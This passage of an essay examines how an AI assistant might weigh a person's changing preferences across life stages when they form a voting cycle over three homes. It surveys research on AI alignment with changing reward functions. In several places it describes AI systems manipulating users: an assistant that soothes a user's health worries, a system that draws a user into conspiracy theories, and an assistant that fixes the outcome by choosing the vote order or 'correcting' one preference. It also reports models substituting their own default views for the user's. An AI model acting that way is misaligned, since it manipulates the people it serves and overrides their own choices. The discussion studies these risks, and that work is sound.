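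Their method also affects how much each period of life counts. Suppose a person has £1 to spend over two periods and gets one unit of utility for each pound spent. In the first period, they count spending in the second at half its value. In the second, they no longer care what they spent in the first. Each self's best outcome is worth 1, so no rescaling is needed. Spending the pound early is worth 1 to the first self and nothing to the second, a total of 1. Spending it late is worth 0.5 to the first self and 1 to the second, a total of 1.5. The rule therefore picks spending late, although the first self would rather spend early.

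The result depends on the assumption that people don't care about their past consumption, and Peitler and Schlag leave open whether this is plausible. The assumption also matters for the choice of a home. If no self cares about past years, but the earlier selves care to some extent about their old age, then comfort in old age counts towards the utilities of all three selves, while comfort in youth counts only towards the first self's. A trustee who adds up those utilities will therefore tend to favour the home that suits the person's last years.

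## What an assistant should do when the selves' majorities form a cycle

Suppose an AI assistant helps choose among the flat (C), the house (S) and the cottage (V) by holding a knock-out vote among the selves, with the original rankings (CSV, SVC and VCS) and one vote for each self. The home that the assistant holds back until the last round always wins, so whoever sets the order in effect chooses the winner.

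| First comparison | Winner | Held back | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or S | C | V | V |
| S or V | S | C | C |
| V or C | V | S | S |

An assistant that counts every vote correctly may still decide which home wins by accident, for instance by comparing the homes in the order they came on the market. With a longer list, every option in the top cycle wins under some order of comparisons. The order makes no difference if one option beats all the others, since that option wins wherever it comes, or if the assistant asks only the present self, whose ranking contains no cycle.

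The assistant keeps this power even if the selves look ahead, because the order of the votes still determines which home wins. Suppose the first vote is between the flat and the house, and the winner then faces the cottage. The flat would lose to the cottage but the house would beat it, so the first vote is really a choice between the cottage and the house. Two of the three selves prefer the house, so they vote for it in the first vote and it goes on to win. By the same reasoning, the cottage wins if the flat comes last, and the flat wins if the house comes last. Each order leads to a different home than it would if the selves didn't look ahead.

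### A random order

If the assistant draws the order by lot, it no longer chooses which home wins. Each home has a one in three chance of coming last in the order and therefore winning. Unlike a maximal lottery, the draw ignores the size of the majorities.

Roberts (2005), in *Condorcet Cycles?*, studied voting that never stops. In each period, voters choose between the current option and another drawn at random, then live with the winner until the next vote. His main example has three voters with the same rankings as the selves at 25, 45 and 65. Each voter values their first choice at 1, their middle choice at m and their last choice at 0, and discounts the future by a factor δ per period.

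His voters all live through every period, whereas a person's selves live one after another. The closest parallel is an assistant that can move the person repeatedly and each time consults simulations of all three selves, each of which cares about the whole sequence of homes.

The voters can settle on one home if m, the value they place on their middle choice, is above 1 − δ/2. If m is below that limit, they may follow the majority cycle forever. When the voters value their middle choices differently, they can settle if at least one of those values is above the limit.

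For example, suppose δ is 0.9, so the limit is 0.55, and m is 0.7. If everyone expects the house to be permanent once chosen, the 25-year-old votes for it even when the alternative is the flat, its first choice. The house forever is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 to that self. The flat is worth 1 in the current period, but a later vote may replace it with the cottage, that self's last choice, so the expected total is only about 6.7.

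By the same argument, either the flat or the cottage can become permanent, and the selves' expectations determine which. An assistant could therefore influence the result by telling the selves which home to expect, even if it drew every comparison at random.

If m is below δ/2, Roberts also finds a "perverse" cycle, in which every move takes the voters to a home that most of them like less than their current one. A self may accept a move from its second choice to its last because that move leads on to its first choice.

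Under repeated random votes, even a Condorcet winner may not be a permanent choice. If the 65-year-old ranks the homes VSC instead of VCS, the house beats both others, but it is only the second choice of the selves at 25 and 65. When δ is 0.9, the house can't be the permanent choice if the 25-year-old values it below 0.55 and the 65-year-old values it below 0.45. In some cases of this kind, no fixed way of voting is consistent with what the voters expect, but a consistent pattern always exists if they may choose at random.

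These are theorems about voters with perfect foresight, not observations of people, but they show that randomizing the order does not always solve the problem. If the purchase is final, an assistant should make all three comparisons before it reports any of them, so that the cycle is visible and the order of the comparisons has no effect.

### Check for mistakes and temporary needs

The assistant should first find out whether the returning preference for the flat over the house is real. People often give different answers to the same close question, as participants in the kidney allocation study did. The assistant should therefore ask again on another day, with different wording, and ask for reasons.

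A real preference may also be temporary. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark based on time-stamped records of people's online activity, separates lasting preferences from short-term intents. For example, an interest that began with a trip or a medical consultation may end with it. If the 65-year-old wants to be near a hospital only for a single course of treatment, the lasting ranking is probably VSC, which would remove the cycle. If the person has a chronic illness, the preference is lasting and the cycle remains.

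The assistant also needs to know when each preference changed. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues distinguish when a simulated user's preference changes from when the user expresses the change, because real conversations don't reveal when or why a preference changed. If each year has one vote, an assistant that dates a change by its first mention gives the earlier outlook too many votes.

These checks can be biased if the assistant applies them only to the most recent answer. When a preference changes and later changes back, the assistant knows which pair of options to examine, but not which of the three answers about that pair is unreliable. The 45-year-old's wish for the house might be the temporary one, since it depends on having children at home. The assistant should look for errors and passing needs in every self's ranking, using old records for the selves it can't ask.

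### Ask whether the person endorses the preference

Some returning preferences are relapses. Suppose the 65-year-old wants the flat again because it is above a casino and an old gambling habit has come back. If the person says at 65 that they don't want to act on this wish, the assistant has a good reason to leave it out of the ranking. But if only the 45-year-old disapproved of the wish, this is a disagreement between two selves, which the vote is meant to settle.

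*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how hard this is to judge. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. She may have relapsed, or reconsidered and decided that the diet wasn't worth it.

Asking her which it is may not be enough. In another version of the example, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging a better diet. She ends up content and endorses what it did, although her earlier self would have been horrified. An assistant should therefore give little weight to an endorsement that it helped to produce. If it has praised city life for years, the 65-year-old's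 approval of the flat is poor evidence that the person would have chosen the flat without that influence.

### How dropping a self decides the result

If these checks don't remove the cycle, the assistant could drop a self so that the remaining rankings satisfy a domain restriction. With three selves this always works, because any two rankings are value-restricted. Dropping a self also partly determines which home the person gets.

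| Self dropped | Home that now loses a comparison 2 to 0 | Unbeaten homes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | C | S and V |
| 45 | S | C and V |
| 65 | V | C and S |

Whichever self the assistant drops, that self's favourite is the home that goes out of contention.

"Correcting" a single preference has a larger effect, although it looks more modest. If any one self swaps two neighbouring homes in its ranking, one of the homes becomes the Condorcet winner. Each home wins under two of the six possible swaps. An assistant that wanted the person to buy a particular home would only have to find fault with one preference of one self.

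The assistant should leave out a preference only for a reason that would hold however the exclusion affected the vote. Evidence of a mistake can be such a reason, and so can the person's own rejection of a relapse, but the wish to avoid a cycle can't. The assistant should write down its grounds for exclusion before it counts the votes, apply them to every self, and tell the person what the result would have been without the exclusions. If it drops selves until the rankings pass a test for single-peakedness or value restriction, passing the test is no longer evidence of how the person has changed.

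### Tell the person about the cycle

To describe the original cycle fairly, the assistant should report all three results and the ages of the selves on each side. Otherwise it may present the last comparison it made as the majority's verdict. The full report also lets the person correct the forecasts, suggest a fourth home, or refuse to have their selves vote. The option to refuse matters if, as Korsgaard's account implies, a vote has authority only over someone who has adopted it.

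Hearing about the cycle may change what the person wants. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people preferred a medical treatment when they read about its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, although the probabilities were the same. Other studies found that people express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. If an assistant starts by saying that the flat loses to the cottage, the flat may look like the weakest home, although each home loses once by the same margin. The assistant can reduce this effect by showing the three results together, but it can't show them to the later selves, who aren't present yet.

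### Act where all the selves agree

The assistant can still act on anything that every self wants. All three selves may want a survey before the purchase, a bedroom on the ground floor or a fair price. But the selves split two to one on each pair of homes, so a unanimity rule can't choose among the three. The assistant can only use it to look for a fourth home that every self prefers to the other three.

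Complete agreement between selves is very demanding, as Peitler and Schlag show for spending over time. Suppose the 25-year-old gives a pound spent at 45 half the weight of a pound spent at 25. To rank every spending plan the same way, the 45-year-old would have to give a pound already spent at 25 twice the weight of one spent at 45. In general, each self would have to care more about past consumption than present consumption, and to care more the further back it lies.

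Waiting for unanimity also has a drawback. If the trust keeps its money in the bank until all the selves agree, the person may spend decades in rented rooms that none of them likes.

### Prefer choices that the person can reverse

If the trust can rent homes instead of buying one, every self can live in its favourite. If the utilities from the earlier example measure the value of one year in each home, moving twice gives a total of 650, compared with 430 for the best single home. The difference equals the value of 22 years in a favourite home, so renting is better unless its extra costs are very high.

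Reversible choices are also useful when the assistant is unsure of its forecasts. Kanwal and Tran recommend that a system give more weight to keeping a person's options open when it is less confident about what the person wants. They call this *empowerment under uncertainty*, where empowerment means roughly how much control a person has over what happens next. An assistant that can't predict how someone will rank the options at 65 has a good reason to recommend a short lease at 25.

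A lease that the person can end may still commit them by changing their preferences. Studies that Kanwal and Tran review found that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their earlier preference was weak. Ten years in the village could therefore create a self that votes for the village. The assistant should also limit how often it reopens the question, or it may lead the person from one option to the next around the cycle.

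### Apply a rule announced in advance

If the purchase has to be final, the assistant can use a rule such as minimax or ranked pairs, which uses all the comparisons at once, so their order doesn't matter. It should announce the rule before it knows which home the rule will select. Otherwise it could choose the rule that favours the home it wants.

The assistant has to announce how it will count votes as well as which rule it will use. Minimax selects the house or produces a tie depending on whether each year or each outlook has one vote, so an assistant that announced only "minimax" could still decide the result by choosing how to count. It should also say in advance how it will break ties and treat near-duplicate homes.

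A rule that the person accepts at 25 binds two selves that had no say in it. The 25-year-old might also accept it because they can foresee the result and like it, so this consent is weaker than it looks. A public rule at least lets the person plan around it and check later whether the assistant followed it.

### Leave the choice to the present self

The assistant may also explain the cycle and then do what the person now wants. Only the present self can answer questions and take responsibility, and forecasts of what the later selves will prefer may be wrong. This argument is strong when the choice mostly affects the next few years or the person can undo it.

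It is weaker for a home that someone will keep for life, because an assistant that chooses when to raise the question also chooses which home the person gets. An event outside the assistant's control, such as the trust's payout date, should determine when the decision is made.

For a final purchase, the assistant can reasonably let the present self decide after showing it the later selves' likely objections. The assistant may recommend a home, but it should say that a majority of the selves would prefer another. If the person can no longer decide, the rule announced in advance is the better fallback, since it at least doesn't depend on the assistant's own preferences.

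### Eight ways to align a system with changing preferences

The case for these steps rests on argument and on evidence about some of their parts, not on a trial with people whose selves form cycles. Much theoretical work in AI is at a similar stage. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's changing preferences a system should try to satisfy when its own actions may change them. They start with the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system moves from state to state by taking actions and receives a reward at each step. In their version, the person's *reward function*, which scores each step, can also change, partly in response to what the system does.

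They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy, or plan of action, is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Choosing a home for life is normatively ambiguous because each self has a different favourite. They compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The table applies these objectives to a purchase at age 25, using the earlier utilities and outlooks of 20, 25 and 20 years, and assuming the purchase doesn't change the person's preferences.

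| Objective | Whose preferences count | Home selected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self's, for its own years | House | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self's, for all years | Cottage | Ignores earlier selves' objections to influence |
| Initial reward | The first self's, for all years | Flat | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves that would exist without the system | House | Gives up on helping preferences improve, and can still reward influence |
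| Constrained real-time reward | Each self's, provided the system doesn't alter how preferences develop | House | Often permits almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The current self's, for the next step only | Flat | Limits planning and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
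| ParetoUD | Every possible self's, compared with doing nothing | Depends on what happens if the system does nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward seems the most natural objective, because each self judges the years it lives through. Carroll and colleagues show its danger with the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure to conspiracy theories is worth −100 by Bob's original preferences, but each further exposure is worth 100 by his new ones. Over three or more steps the gains exceed the loss, so a system that maximizes real-time reward keeps exposing him.

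They also prove a theorem for cases with two reward functions where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's long-run average real-time reward would be higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence either. For example, clickbait brings a recommender system an immediate reward, and the loss of the user's trust comes later.

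Optimising only for a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that optimises for his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and to remain one. Similarly, an assistant that served only the 25-year-old self would keep the person in the flat through the 25 years in which they like it least.

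ParetoUD comes closest to requiring agreement among selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the UD in the name) if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among these policies, the system must choose one that can't be replaced by another that is better for some selves and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed ParetoUD, found that the other seven objectives can all lead to policies that some self would rank below doing nothing.

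When three homes form a cycle, ParetoUD permits too little or too much, depending on what happens if the assistant does nothing. If the person already lives in one of the three and would stay there, the self who likes that home best would veto the other two. If the person would end up somewhere that every self likes less than all three, ParetoUD permits all three and can't choose among them, because each is some self's favourite. ParetoUD also gives a veto to possible selves that only the system's influence could create, such as the conspiracy theorist in Bob's case.

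The examples and the theorem show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the person's reward functions and how they change, and point out that the conflict remains even then. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how best to help someone who changes.

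### Limits on how a system may change preferences

Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD, so it would probably recommend inaction in many real cases. Since any system that people use for long will influence them, they propose to regulate the influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, a system tries to increase its estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

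- *Inner coherence* limits the conflict between the person's layers of preference.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how far the person, looking back at the end, would prefer that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence* limits how much and how fast the person's preferences may depart from what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to increase factual errors that shape the person's preferences.
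- *Empowerment under uncertainty* is the rule about keeping options open.

Requiring inner coherence wouldn't remove the cycle among the three homes, because each self can be perfectly coherent. Reflective endorsement would favour the cottage, since the last self is the one who judges. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer window instead, but a window that included all three selves would bring back their disagreement.

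Bounded influence addresses the risk that an assistant will change the person's preferences, and a cycle makes that risk worse. Instead of dropping a self, the assistant could end the cycle by getting one self to swap two homes that are adjacent in its ranking. A limit on total influence might allow such a small change, although it would decide where the person lives for life. When the selves are this evenly divided, the assistant should also consider how even a slight influence on their preferences could affect the vote.

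Kanwal and Tran offer the proposal as a formal sketch and have not tested it. They leave open how to measure each quantity, how strict the limits should be and what baseline to use. They also acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

### Models that act for a person's long-term interests

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language models judge people's interests over time. It used a distinction from political theory between a *delegate*, who votes as the people it represents would, and a *trustee*, who uses its own judgement about what is good for them. The study used GPT-4o to write 100 biographies of imaginary Americans, then had four models vote on policies for each person.

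As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well a yes or a no vote would serve the person, either in six successive five-year periods or in the short and long term. Fulay and colleagues combined these estimates using different weights for the future. They also recorded each model's default vote, given without any biography.

On contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the models' own defaults more often than delegates did. GPT-4o agreed with its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee, and Claude Sonnet 57 and 72 per cent. On average across the models, agreement rose most for imaginary Republicans, from 19 to 62 per cent, and fell slightly for imaginary Democrats, from 92 to 86 per cent.

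On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, most of the models moved towards the expert position when acting as trustees. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. But every model's default already matched the experts' view on these topics, so the shift may come from the same pull towards the default rather than from better judgement about each person.

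Fulay and colleagues caution that models wrote the biographies, so the study can't show whether the delegates predicted real votes correctly or the trustees served anyone's real interests. The models tested are also well behind current ones. The two larger models generally differed more between the two roles, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

Models in the study didn't rank options for a person's later selves, but an assistant that simulates the 65-year-old faces a similar risk. If its own default is that older people should live near a hospital, it may rank the flat above the house at 65 without good evidence about this person, and so create a cycle. A different default could hide a real cycle. The assistant can test for this by ranking the homes once with no person described and once for each simulated self. If the later selves' rankings are closer to its default than to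 anything the person has said, it shouldn't count them as votes.
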